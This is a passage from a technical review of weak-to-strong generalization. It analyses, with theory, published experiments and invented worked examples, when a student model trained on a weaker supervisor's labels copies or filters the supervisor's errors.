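The student's predictions are close to zero, but their sign is always right, so its accuracy is 100% and it copies none of the supervisor's wrong answers. The copied share of squared error, however, is $0.81/1.8 = 0.45$. The two measures differ because random flips shrink the average label towards zero, and the student can represent this shrunken version of the truth, so it copies the supervisor's lack of confidence.

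For any flip rate $\rho$ below one half, the same calculation gives a supervisor's error of $4\rho$, a student's error of $4\rho^2$ and a copied share of $\rho$. Under squared error, a supervisor that errs at random therefore has its largest copied share when it is weakest, contrary to the hypothesis. The student's error always falls as the supervisor improves. It is 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 at flip rates of 45%, 25% and 10%. The student's accuracy is 100% at all three rates.

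van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, set out the general result. If $\eta$ is the probability that the true label is positive, random flips change it to $(1-2\rho)\eta + \rho$. This is above one half exactly when $\eta$ is, so a student that can represent any function will choose the same answers, whichever of the usual losses it trains on. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) contains an especially transparent case, a classifier built from the average of all the examples, with the negative ones subtracted. Flips multiply that average by $1-2\rho$, which alters no decision.

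The result has limits even for purely random errors. At a flip rate of one half, the labels contain no information and the student can only guess. The student needs a lot of data when the rate is close to one half. If it has to learn the answer to each kind of question separately, by taking the majority of its labels, it needs roughly 900 labels per kind to be right 99.9% of the time at a flip rate of 45%, but about 30 at 25%.

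A student with a narrow function class can also fail outright. van Rooyen and colleagues describe Long and Servedio's 2010 dataset, on which logistic regression does no better than random guessing at any flip rate above zero, although a linear rule separates the clean data perfectly. Squared error does not have this weakness, and van Rooyen and colleagues show that a strong penalty on large weights removes it for most standard methods. The dataset was designed as a worst case, so it shows only that random errors can harm some students.

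### When a weak supervisor errs by a rule

If we replace the random supervisor with one that has learned nothing and always predicts the average, which is zero, the supervisor's squared error is 1. The student can represent a constant prediction, so it copies the supervisor exactly, with a misfit of zero, a copied share of 1 and an error of 1. Because zero has no sign, the student's accuracy is that of a coin toss.

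This supervisor has a lower squared error than the one that flips 45% of its labels (1.0 against 1.8), but its student has a higher squared error (1.0 against 0.81). The copied share is 2.2 times as large for this supervisor, more than the factor of 1.8 that the condition requires. Judged by accuracy, the supervisor that flips 45% of its labels is the better one, and it also gives the better student. Whether a pair of supervisors is an example of the hypothesis can therefore depend on how one measures strength.

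The table compares both weak supervisors with a mid-strength one, which follows a shortcut that is correct on 75% of questions, and a strong one, which makes errors that follow a rule on 10% of questions. The student can represent the truth and both rules, and it has unlimited data.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's squared error | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's squared error | Student's accuracy |
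|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, flips 45% of labels at random | 1.8 | 55% | 0.81 | 100% |
| Weak, always predicts the average | 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
| Middling, follows a shortcut | 1.0 | 75% | 1.0 | 75% |
| Strong, errs by a rule | 0.4 | 90% | 0.4 | 90% |

If the weak supervisor flips labels at random, the student's accuracy goes from 100% to 75% to 90% as the supervisor improves from weak to middling to strong, and there is a danger zone by either measure. If the weak supervisor predicts the average instead, the student's accuracy rises from 50% to 75% to 90%, and there is no danger zone. The middling and strong supervisors are the same in both cases, so whether the hypothesis holds depends on what kind of errors the weak supervisor makes.

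A real supervisor is unlikely to match either extreme. A model that has learned a little but lacks confidence makes predictions that lean towards the average without reaching it. Heavy regularization, a strong penalty on large weights, has this effect. Moniri and Hassani (*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2025) analysed students that learn from such supervisors under a penalty of their own. They found that the student beats an over-regularized supervisor under some combinations of penalties. When the supervisor's penalty was already optimal, a student whose features suited the task poorly never beat the supervisor, but one with better features could. A supervisor whose predictions lean towards the average can therefore still teach a student something, as long as they have not reached the average.

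Lang and colleagues point out that a weak model's mistakes follow from its input. Those mistakes can therefore look like random flips only to a student that cannot represent, or does not learn, the rule behind them.

Whether a danger zone exists may also depend on the format of the labels. A small model that has learned almost nothing will plausibly give every question a probability close to 50%, with small fluctuations. If the student trains on these probabilities, as it did in Burns and colleagues' language experiments, the supervisor is close to one that predicts the average. If the experimenters round the probabilities to yes or no, each fluctuation becomes a definite answer, and the labels look more like random flips.

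### Errors that a student could copy but does not

The model assumes that a student copies all the error it can represent. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that this assumption can fail when data is limited, even with a supervisor close to chance.

The supervisor is a linear classifier with far more features than training examples. It trains on $n$ true labels, and its accuracy approaches 50% as the problem grows. The student has all of the supervisor's features and more, so it could imitate the supervisor perfectly. The direction that determines the true answer stands out more strongly in the student's features. The student trains on more labels, $m = n^u$ weak labels with $u$ above 1, and fits all of them exactly with the smallest possible weights.

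Wu and Sahai find a threshold for $u$ above which the student's error rate goes to zero as the problem grows, and below which the student does no better than chance. The theorem also requires the number of weak labels to stay under an upper limit. They need this limit for technical reasons but believe it is close to a real one.

The student succeeds because the supervisor's rule contains a faint trace of the truth, along with many small contributions from irrelevant features. The student's features amplify the trace, while the irrelevant contributions remain scattered. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of signal to contamination in the student's predictions, its accuracy is

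$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan \lambda}{\pi}$$

A ratio of 0.1 gives 53%, a ratio of 1 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. The supervisor's rule is fixed and the student can represent it, so $\varphi E$ would predict complete copying, but with limited data the errors behave more like random flips.

This supports the weak end of the mid-strength hypothesis, but only in a model designed to make the true direction prominent in the student's features. The sharp threshold holds only in the limit, and in simulations with $n = 50$, the student's accuracy rose gradually as the number of weak labels grew.

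Wu and Sahai expect two changes to bring imitation back, though they prove neither. One is to give the student many more weak labels than it has features. The other is to use a supervisor that relies mainly on a wrong direction moderately prominent in the student's features. With enough weak labels, the student would learn that direction too. A shortcut learned by a mid-strength supervisor might well be such a direction, but their model does not connect a direction's prominence to the supervisor's strength.

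## Experiments that change the kind of error and keep its rate fixed

If students copy some kinds of error more than others, two supervisors that make the same number of errors, but of different kinds, should produce different students. Burns and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their paper, using artificial supervisors whose mistakes they could control.

### Supervisors that see only some of the student's features

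Burns and colleagues ran SciQ, a dataset of simple science questions, through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded the model's internal representation of each question as a list of $d$ numbers. The student was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers, using learned weights. Each supervisor was also a linear probe, but it could use only the first $k$ numbers, so a larger $k$ gave it more information. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions with true labels, then labeled another 13,000 with a definite yes or no, and the student trained on those labels.

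The student can reproduce any of these supervisors exactly by giving zero weight to the numbers that the supervisor lacked. The formulas for linear students would therefore predict a copied share of 1 and no gain. Burns and colleagues found no substantial improvement over the supervisors. On test questions, the students agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right. Agreement was below 100%, probably because the data was finite and the training method lightly penalised large weights.

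The team then replaced each supervisor's labels with true labels, flipping just enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student was now substantially more accurate than its labels.

In a third variant, they started with the supervisor that used 300 numbers and flipped various fractions of its labels at random. The student's accuracy was close to that supervisor's accuracy before the flips. The student filtered out the added noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes, so the noisier labels were about as useful as the originals.

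For linear regression, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) derives a similar split between copied and filtered error and adds a separate term for relevant information the teacher lacks. A student that fits such a teacher's labels discards information it could have used. The SciQ supervisors are a clear case, since fitting their labels trains the student to ignore the numbers the supervisors had no access to.

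The first two variants together include the copyable and random errors needed for a danger zone, but Burns and colleagues switched between the two kinds by hand. A supervisor's errors never change from one kind to the other as $k$ grows, because the student can copy all of them at every $k$.

For the same reason, the student's accuracy should follow the supervisor's as $k$ grows, dipping in the middle only if the supervisor's does. Burns and colleagues don't mention a dip, and they don't report accuracies for individual values of $k$.

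The experiment bears on the weak end of the hypothesis. A supervisor given very few numbers is poor at the task, but it still follows a rule. The team rounded its predictions to yes or no, which can make an uncertain supervisor's labels look random, but the student could still copy them because it had the same numbers. Burns and colleagues gave the student those numbers by design, so the result does not show how often a real student can detect what its weak supervisor's labels depend on.

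A student also needs enough labels to copy its teacher completely. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a linear student with the same features as its teacher cannot fully reproduce the teacher from a small number of weak labels, because those labels determine only some of the student's weights. The SciQ students might have copied less with far fewer than 13,000 labels.

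### Six kinds of error on language tasks

For a broader comparison, Burns and colleagues went back to their language datasets and made several sets of weak labels for each, all with the same error rate as a particular weak model. One set was that model's own labels. For each of the others, they started from true labels and flipped the labels of:

- random questions
- the longest questions, by number of characters
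- the shortest questions
- the questions on which the strong ceiling was least confident
- the questions that the strong ceiling answered correctly with the most confidence

They plotted the PGR for each dataset but did not tabulate the values. They write that generalization "can vary wildly" with the structure of the errors, even though all the label sets are equally accurate. They also note that it is trivial to find errors from which students generalize well, such as random noise, and that these are of little use for understanding how people err.

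An invented example shows how much the location of the errors can matter. Suppose each question has a single feature, a score $s$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the true answer is yes (+1) if $s$ is positive and no (−1) if it is negative. The student predicts $w \cdot s$, where the slope $w$ is fitted to minimise squared error on the labels. Its answers are all correct if $w$ is positive and all wrong if $w$ is negative. The best slope here is three times the average product of $s$ and the label.

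| Which 30% of labels are wrong | Student's slope | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (true labels) | 1.50 | 100% |
| Random questions | 0.60 | 100% |
| Questions with scores nearest zero | 1.23 | 100% |
| Questions with scores furthest from zero | −0.03 | 0% |

Questions far from zero affect the slope most, so wrong labels there do the most damage. Wrong labels near zero do less harm than random ones. In the bottom row, an error rate of 25% would give a slope of 0.19, and the student would get every question right. The slope changes sign at an error rate of about 29%. A real fine-tuned model would not be this brittle, but the example suggests why flipping the ceiling's most confident correct answers might be especially harmful. The misfit theorem does not rule out this harm, because a straight line cannot represent a yes-or-no target.

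The length errors are unrealistic because a supervisor that gets exactly the longest questions wrong must find the right answer to each one and give the opposite, which no weak model does. A realistic length shortcut would be to say yes to every long question, which is wrong only when the answer is no. The rule is also hard for some students to represent. If length is unrelated to the answer, the flipped labels would act as random noise for a linear student in the example above, and it would end up with the same slope of 0.60. To copy them, it would need a feature that combines length with the correct answer. A fully fine-tuned network can learn such a combination.

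#### Agreement during training

Burns and colleagues also tracked student-supervisor agreement during training on three of the datasets. Random errors keep agreement low. If a supervisor errs at random on 30% of yes-or-no questions and a student is right on 90%, they agree on

$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 66\%$$

of the questions. This is below the supervisor's accuracy of 70%. The student repeats 10% of the supervisor's mistakes purely by chance, because it is wrong on 10% of everything. A copied share counted in questions should therefore be compared with the student's own error rate, and not with zero.

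When the errors were random, the students often improved throughout training, learning the signal in the labels without the errors. With a real supervisor's labels, they often improved at first and later began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. When the errors followed an easy rule, such as the one for the longest questions, the students started to overfit much sooner. Real supervisors' errors therefore seem harder to copy than a simple length rule and easier than noise, although this evidence comes from only three datasets.

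### Natural errors compared with random ones

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) contains a similar comparison for models that learn addition partly from their own answers. Models still did well when the experimenters replaced up to 80% of the correct sums with random numbers of the same length. Models trained on self-generated answers did worse than models trained on randomly corrupted labels of comparable accuracy, with the same amount of data and training.

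This is good evidence that a model's natural errors can do more harm than random ones, but the supervisor here is the student's own earlier self rather than a weaker model, and its errors are probably unusually easy for the student to copy. Addition also tolerates random errors unusually well. Random wrong sums are scattered over many numbers, so the correct sum can remain the most common label even when most labels are wrong, whereas all the wrong labels on a yes-or-no question give the same answer.

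Goel and colleagues asked whether the similarity between a supervisor and its student before training predicts how much the student gains. They paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, and tested the 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues. They found larger gains for pairs that were less alike. They proposed that a student starting at 60% accuracy can learn from a 70% supervisor and reach 75% because the two know different things. The supervisors' accuracy varied along with their errors, so this is a correlation, not a comparison at equal accuracy. Still, it suggests that the results with artificial errors have a counterpart in natural ones.

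### Writing the supervisor's answer into the question

Burns and colleagues feared that superhuman models would be able to easily imitate people. To test an extreme case of this, they added the supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", to every prompt and asked the student what it thought.

With plain fine-tuning, the average PGR across tasks fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 (± 0.003). With the confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for confident answers even when they contradict the labels, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046 (± 0.108). The large spread fits their remark that the confidence loss still achieved some generalization on several tasks.

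The comparison is unusually well controlled because the supervisor makes the same mistakes before and after, and the only difference is that the student can now see a feature that predicts them perfectly. The trainee's typed and handwritten essays differed in the same way. However, no realistic supervisor leaves its answer in the question, so the experiment shows an extreme case of copying rather than how much to expect.

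These numbers also give a rough estimate of how much copyable errors can increase a student's shortfall from the ceiling. By the definition of PGR, that shortfall is $(1-\text{PGR})$ times the supervisor's. Under plain fine-tuning, writing the answer into the prompt raised $1-\text{PGR}$ from about 0.8 to 0.998, so the student's shortfall grew by about a quarter. Under the confidence loss, $1-\text{PGR}$ rose from about 0.2 to 0.954, so the shortfall became almost five times as large.

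If a supervisor with ordinary errors is replaced by a better one whose errors are this easy to copy, the student can end up worse. Under plain fine-tuning, this happens only if the new supervisor closes less than about 20% of the old one's shortfall. Under the confidence loss, the threshold is about 79%. A training method that normally filters errors well could therefore have a much wider range of supervisor improvements that harm the student, because the student loses more when the filtering fails. The calculation averages over tasks that differ a lot and assumes the worst case for the new supervisor, so it bounds the risk without showing that the risk is real.

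### Supervisors that learn a shortcut from skewed data

Burns and colleagues imposed artificial rules. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) let the supervisor acquire its own rules. A spurious correlation is a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training data without determining it. If most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, a classifier can do well by looking at the background. The minority group consists of the exceptions, such as cows in a desert.

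The minority makes up a fraction $\eta_\ell$ of the labelled data that the supervisor trains on and a fraction $\eta_u$ of the supervisor-labelled data that the student trains on. Liu and colleagues analysed linear models in which both fractions can vary.

#### The theory

In their model, both the supervisor and the student can represent the truth perfectly. The supervisor makes errors only because its labels are noisy and it has too few of them to average out the noise. Its features also mix information about the answer with information about the group, and the student's features separate the two better.

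The formulas are simplest when the supervisor and student represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of weak labels. Up to a common factor, and leaving out the noise that no model can predict, the errors are then

$$\text{supervisor's error} = p + m(\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2$$

$$\text{student's error} = 1 + m(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the minority fraction in the test data, $m$ measures how far apart the two groups are in the supervisor's features, and $p$, which is at least 2, measures how many extra features the supervisor has to fit.

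The student's error depends on the gap between the two training mixes because the supervisor's rule is most reliable for the mix of groups it trained on, just as a line fitted to noisy points is most reliable near their centre. The student cannot see the features that the supervisor uses to tell the groups apart, so it learns the average of the supervisor's error over the unlabelled data. That average is smallest when the unlabelled data has the same mix as the supervisor's training data.

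The table applies the formulas to a balanced test set, with $m = 25$ and $p = 2$ chosen for illustration.

| Minority in supervisor's training data | Minority in student's training data | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6 | 1 |
| 10% | 50% | 6 | 5 |
| 50% | 10% | 2 | 5 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 1 |

The student always beats its supervisor when the two mixes match. When they differ, it may do worse, as in the third row. In Liu and colleagues' example, with fractions of 0.4 for the supervisor and 0.1 for the student, the student does worse than its supervisor if $m$ is more than $12.5(p-1)$. They also find that gains shrink as the supervisor and student represent the groups more similarly, which agrees with Goel and colleagues' results.

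In the first and third rows, the supervisor that does better on the balanced test produces the worse student, although Liu and colleagues do not make this comparison. When 10% of the student's training data are minority examples, replacing the skewed supervisor with the balanced one cuts the supervisor's error on the balanced test from 6 to 2 and raises the student's error from 1 to 5. On data with the same 10% share of minority examples, however, the skewed supervisor's error is 2 and the balanced one's is 6. The condition for a danger zone assumed that the student is trained and tested on the same kind of data. When the two differ, a supervisor can improve on the test while its labels get worse, and the student can do worse even if mid-range strength has no special effect.

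#### The image benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four image datasets with five pretrained vision models, which make ten pairs of supervisor and student. They froze the models and trained only the final classification layer. All the test sets were balanced. In the table, the natural minority share is the minority fraction in each dataset's original training set. The theory predicts that as the student's data becomes more balanced, the gain rises if the supervisor was trained on balanced data and falls if it was trained on the natural, skewed mix. The last two columns count the pairs whose average accuracy changed as predicted.

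| Dataset | Spurious pattern | Natural minority share | Gain rose, balanced supervisor | Gain fell, skewed supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird and background | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | Age and gender of a face | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog and indoor or outdoor scene | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | Object and background | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

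The right-hand column is more surprising. Each supervisor and its test score stay the same as the student's data changes, so a falling gain means that the student gets worse. Balancing the data, the standard remedy for a spurious correlation, usually made the student worse here because the labels came from a supervisor that had learned the shortcut. The counts agree with the theory in 68 of 80 cases, but these are not independent tests because the ten pairs share five models.

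The benchmarks do not hold the supervisor's error rate fixed, so they do not separate the effects of the kind of error and the error rate. Suppose a supervisor correctly labels 95% of majority images but only 60% of minority images. If 5% of the student's images come from the minority, about 7% of its labels are wrong. If half do, 22.5% are wrong. The extra errors are systematic because they follow the background, but the error rate also more than triples. Comparing these labels with labels that have the same number of random flips would show how much of the harm comes from the pattern.

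#### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy. After the student has trained on all the weak labels, they pick the fraction of the examples on which it is most confident and retrain it on those. The retraining uses generalized cross-entropy, a loss that penalises disagreement with a label less harshly than ordinary cross-entropy. If the student gives the labelled answer a probability of $P$, the loss is

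$$\frac{1 - P^q}{q}$$

where $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. If a student gives the labelled answer a probability of 1%, ordinary cross-entropy is 4.6, but the generalized loss with $q = 0.7$ is 1.4. One wrong label therefore has less influence on the student.

The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and data mix. The mean relative improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9. On Waterbirds, the remedy improved accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by 21%, and it gave larger improvements than the confidence loss did.

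When the supervisor had learned from skewed data and the student's images were balanced, most of the benefit came from choosing the confident examples. Using all the examples lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 1 point or less. On the three datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, the confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, and the supervisor had labelled nearly all of them correctly. Selection therefore removes many of the systematic errors by dropping the minority examples where they occur. This worked well on these benchmarks, but it could fail if the student is also confident about the examples on which the shortcut goes wrong.

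### Measuring copyable error at each strength

In all these experiments, something other than the supervisor's strength determines the kind of error. The experimenters choose it on the language tasks, and the mix of groups shapes it on the image benchmarks. In the SciQ series the supervisor gets stronger, but the experimental design makes its errors copyable. The results make it hard to argue that only a supervisor's accuracy matters, but they do not show whether an ordinary model's errors become more copyable as it goes from weak to mid-strength.

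A small extension of the six-error comparison could measure this. For each of many supervisor sizes, an experimenter could train one student on the supervisor's labels and another on true labels with the same number flipped at random. If the error rate is well below 50% and there are enough labels, the student trained on random flips should come close to the ceiling. The gap between the two students' error rates then approximates $\varphi E$, the total error that the student copies from the real supervisor. The demanding version of the hypothesis predicts that this gap widens and then narrows as supervisors get larger. Burns and colleagues had both kinds of label for their language datasets but do not discuss how the gap changes with the supervisor's size.

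## How training length and data volume decide which errors are copied

The gap between a student trained on a real supervisor's labels and one trained on labels with random flips also depends on when training stops. A student that can represent two patterns may learn a simple one from a few hundred examples but need far more for an irregular one. Students most readily imitate the errors they can represent and learn early.

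### How fast a student learns each part of the labels

Consider a linear student with fixed features that starts from zero and trains by gradient descent on squared error, with unlimited weak labels. Its features vary more in some directions than in others, and it learns faster along the directions that vary more. After training for a time $t$, it has learned a fraction

$$s_i = 1 - e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

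of whatever the labels contain along direction $i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the speed for that direction. This applies to the truth and to the supervisor's errors alike. If the truth has a component $a_i$ in that direction and the supervisor's error a component $e_i$, then

$$\text{student's error} = \sum_i \big((1-s_i)\,a_i - s_i\,e_i\big)^2$$

The first term in the brackets is the part of the truth that the student has not learned yet, and the second is the error it has already copied. With longer training, the first shrinks and the second grows. Stopping early helps when the truth lies mostly in fast directions and the errors in slow ones.

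In the invented example below, the student learns the truth at speed 1, a crude rule at 0.1, an elaborate rule at 0.01 and irregular errors at 0.0001. The truth and the three kinds of error lie in separate directions.

| Supervisor | Crude-rule error | Elaborate-rule error | Irregular error | Total error | Student's error, $t=20$ | Student's error, $t=500$ | Student's error, $t=100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
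| Weakest | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.400 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.112 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
| Third | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.007 | 0.197 | 0.200 |
| Strongest | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.049 | 0.100 |

After short training, the second supervisor has the worst student. After longer training, the third does, because the student has now learned the elaborate rule too. The supervisor strength that produces the worst student therefore shifts as training continues. After very long training, the student copies everything, so every improvement in the supervisor helps and mid-strength supervisors no longer produce the worst students.

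### Overfitting within a single epoch

Burns and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in language models, which have no fixed set of directions. With unlimited data, students should imitate their supervisors perfectly, but these students trained on limited data for only a few epochs (passes through the data). When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then started to drop well before the end of the first epoch, whereas it typically rose throughout when the gap was small.

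Overfitting usually means memorizing particular training examples, which takes repeated passes. Every example is new in the first epoch, so the student must instead have been learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes. During that epoch, training longer is also the same as training on more labels.

To measure the damage, Burns and colleagues used true labels, which a real developer would not have, to choose the best point to stop training. They compared this with two realistic alternatives, training to the end and stopping when the student best matched the weak labels.

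| Task | Compared with | Improvement in PGR from stopping at the best point |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | End of training | about 5 points |
| Language tasks | End of training | 15 points |
| Language tasks | Stopping by weak labels | 10 points |
| Language tasks, large gaps, plain fine-tuning | Stopping by weak labels | 15 points |
| Language tasks, large gaps, confidence loss | Stopping by weak labels | about 5 points |

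A difference of five points is larger than it seems in reward modelling, because students there usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Using weak labels to decide when to stop training works poorly because a student that copies the supervisor's systematic errors also agrees with it more on new examples. The figures may be slightly too high, since the best of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck.

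For a given student, the gap is largest with the weakest supervisor, which counts against the assumption that very weak supervisors' errors are too irregular to learn. However, a student far more accurate than its supervisor also has more accuracy to lose by copying, so the drop does not show that it copies a larger share of the errors.

If long training hurts the students of the weakest supervisors most, it makes a danger zone around mid-strength supervisors less likely. Better early stopping could make one more likely, by improving the students of the weakest supervisors and leaving those of mid-strength supervisors about the same.

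### Why a student corrects labels first and copies them later

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a case in which a small network first corrects its supervisor's mistakes. Each input consists of three patches, two containing signals about the answer and one containing random noise. A linear model can use the easy signals. The hard signals can appear with either a plus or a minus sign, so a linear model's responses to them cancel out. An input may contain two easy signals, two hard ones, or one of each.

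The supervisor is linear and the student is a two-layer network that could answer every question correctly.

1. The supervisor learns the easy signal. It labels nearly all the inputs that contain one correctly, and is right on only half of those with hard signals alone.
2. The student trains on these labels. Inputs with both signals have correct labels thanks to the easy signal, and the student learns the hard signal from them.
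3. If there are plenty of labels, the student soon reaches a point where it gives the true answer on every training example, including the ones that the supervisor mislabelled.
4. With further training, the student fits the wrong labels too and loses what it learned about the hard signal.

Oh and colleagues prove the first three steps and observe the fourth in experiments. They attribute the fourth to examples influencing training less once the student fits them well. Under the loss they use, an example's influence is $1/(1+e^{z})$, where $z$ is the student's confidence, counted as positive if it agrees with the label and negative if it disagrees. At a confidence of 4, a correctly labelled example that the student answers correctly has an influence of 0.018, and a mislabelled one that it answers correctly has an influence of 0.982. If 15% of the labels are wrong, the mislabelled examples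 together have almost ten times as much influence as the correctly labelled ones.

The supervisor's guesses on the hard inputs depend on the noise patch through a fixed linear rule, so they are not truly random. Two filters with opposite signs would let the student reproduce that rule exactly. The formula $\varphi E$ would therefore predict that the student copies every error, but at the third step it has copied none.

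In the simulation, the supervisor was 85.1% accurate. A student trained on 20,000 weak labels came close to perfect accuracy early on, then got worse with further training. Overtrained students generally ended up at about the supervisor's accuracy or below it.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes a similar risk, that excessive training could make a student forget a hard skill it learned in pretraining, though the paper does not prove this. In the paper's example, the student reasons well but does not know a particular language, and the supervisor can teach it the vocabulary and grammar, which are the easy skill. Moniri and Hassani prove that one large update on the supervisor's labels teaches the easy skill without erasing the hard one.

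### Too few labels and too many

With few labels, Oh and colleagues' student mostly memorizes the noise patches. It fits every label, including the wrong ones, and may still answer new questions well if there are enough examples for the hard signal to accumulate. The number required is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma^4 d}{p_b^2\,\|\nu\|^4}$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $d$ the size of a patch, $p_b$ the fraction of inputs with both signals and $\|\nu\|$ the strength of the hard signal. A hard signal half as strong requires 16 times as many labels. In the simulation, the formula gives about 150 labels, apart from an unspecified constant. The student failed to improve on its supervisor with 75 labels and succeeded with 2,000.

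The researchers also tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to make them hard to see, surrounded each digit with noise, and joined digits in pairs that were both even or both odd. The task was to classify each pair as even or odd. The student trained for 300 epochs each time, and the accuracies are averages over five runs.

| Weak labels | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain in points |
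|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | 2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | 0.7 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | 0.7 |

The gain rises and then falls as the number of labels increases, but the evidence for the fall is weak because the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 4 points across runs.

These results concern supervisors of roughly constant strength. The theorems require inputs with both signals to be far more common than inputs with only hard ones, so the supervisor must make few errors. They therefore don't establish what happens when the supervisor is weak.

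The linear student in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* is the simplest case of the upper end of the range. It has the same $p$ features as its supervisor. If it trains until it fits its labels, it copies the supervisor exactly when it has at least $p$ labels. With $m < p$ labels, it keeps a fraction of the supervisor's rule in each direction, and these fractions sum to $m$. It keeps more along directions where the features vary a lot, so it improves on the supervisor if the truth is concentrated there and the errors are not. The same paper cites a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding supervisor-labelled examples beyond some point pushed the gain towards zero even when a large capability gap remained.

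In Wu and Sahai's model, with the number of supervisor features fixed, a student needs ten times as many weak labels to succeed if the true direction stands out ten times less in its supervisor's features. The upper limit in their theorem also falls as the supervisor gets weaker. With a fixed number of labels in the range they cover, a better supervisor can therefore move the student from chance to near-perfect accuracy but cannot do the reverse, so there is no danger zone.

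### Penalties and stopping early

A heavy penalty on large weights has much the same effect as stopping training early. In a direction learned at speed $\lambda_i$, a penalty of $\kappa$ lets the student learn a fraction $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\kappa)$ of what the labels contain. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that a student with a suitable penalty can improve faster with more data than its supervisor, but the paper's analysis does not cover early stopping.

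Moniri and Hassani work out when a penalty helps a student whose features all vary equally. The best penalty for the supervisor is the noise variance times the number of features, divided by the number of true labels. The student can do better than the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty is below this level. Even then, the student's own penalty matters. A student with more labels than features does better with any small enough penalty, while a student with fewer labels than features needs a penalty in a certain range, and in some settings no penalty works.

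Their model also yields a case, which they do not discuss, where a better supervisor gives a worse student. The case has 500 features, 2,000 true labels, a noise variance of 1 and unlimited weak labels. The best supervisor penalty is 0.25. A student with penalty $\kappa$ divides each of the supervisor's weights by $1+\kappa$. The errors below leave out the noise that no model can predict.

| Supervisor's penalty | Supervisor's error | Student's error, no penalty | Student's error, penalty of 0.5 |
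|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 (the best) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Without a penalty, each student copies its supervisor, so the better supervisor gives the better student. With a student penalty above about 0.21, such as 0.5, the worse supervisor gives the better student, even though no shortcut is involved. The penalty shrinks the student's weights, which corrects weights that are too large but makes weights that were already the right size too small, as in Li and Cai's example of a student that halves whatever it learns. Experimenters who use the same training settings for every student could therefore find a danger zone, and tuning the settings for each supervisor might remove it.

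*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) shows that, in networks where only the last layer trains, a student's error is at least the square of its supervisor's, even at the best stopping point. A supervisor that is as good as its features allow, with an error of $E$ on a target of mean squared size 1, predicts only a fraction $1-E$ of the target, plus an unrelated part. A student that filters out all of the unrelated part still copies the shortfall, which adds $E^2$ to its error. The supervisors in the first table have no such shortfall, so their students can have errors below $E^2$. With the shortfall, supervisor errors of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 give minimum student errors of 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01. This minimum falls steadily as supervisors improve, so a danger zone could only come from students whose errors stay well above it.

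### Training until the student agrees with its supervisor

Full fine-tuning can also take a student back to its supervisor's level. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive limits on the student's error that do not require a convex function class. If $E$ is the supervisor's error, $D$ is the student's disagreement with the supervisor and $C$ is a constant, with error and disagreement both measured by KL divergence, then

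$$E - C\sqrt{D} \;\le\; \text{student's error} \;\le\; E + C\sqrt{D}$$

Training reduces $D$ and so brings the student's error towards the supervisor's, from whichever side it starts. For two supervisors with errors $E_1 > E_2$, the better one can give a worse student only if

$$C\big(\sqrt{D_1} + \sqrt{D_2}\big) > E_1 - E_2$$

A danger zone therefore needs students that still disagree with their supervisors, and it must disappear if training makes the disagreement small enough.

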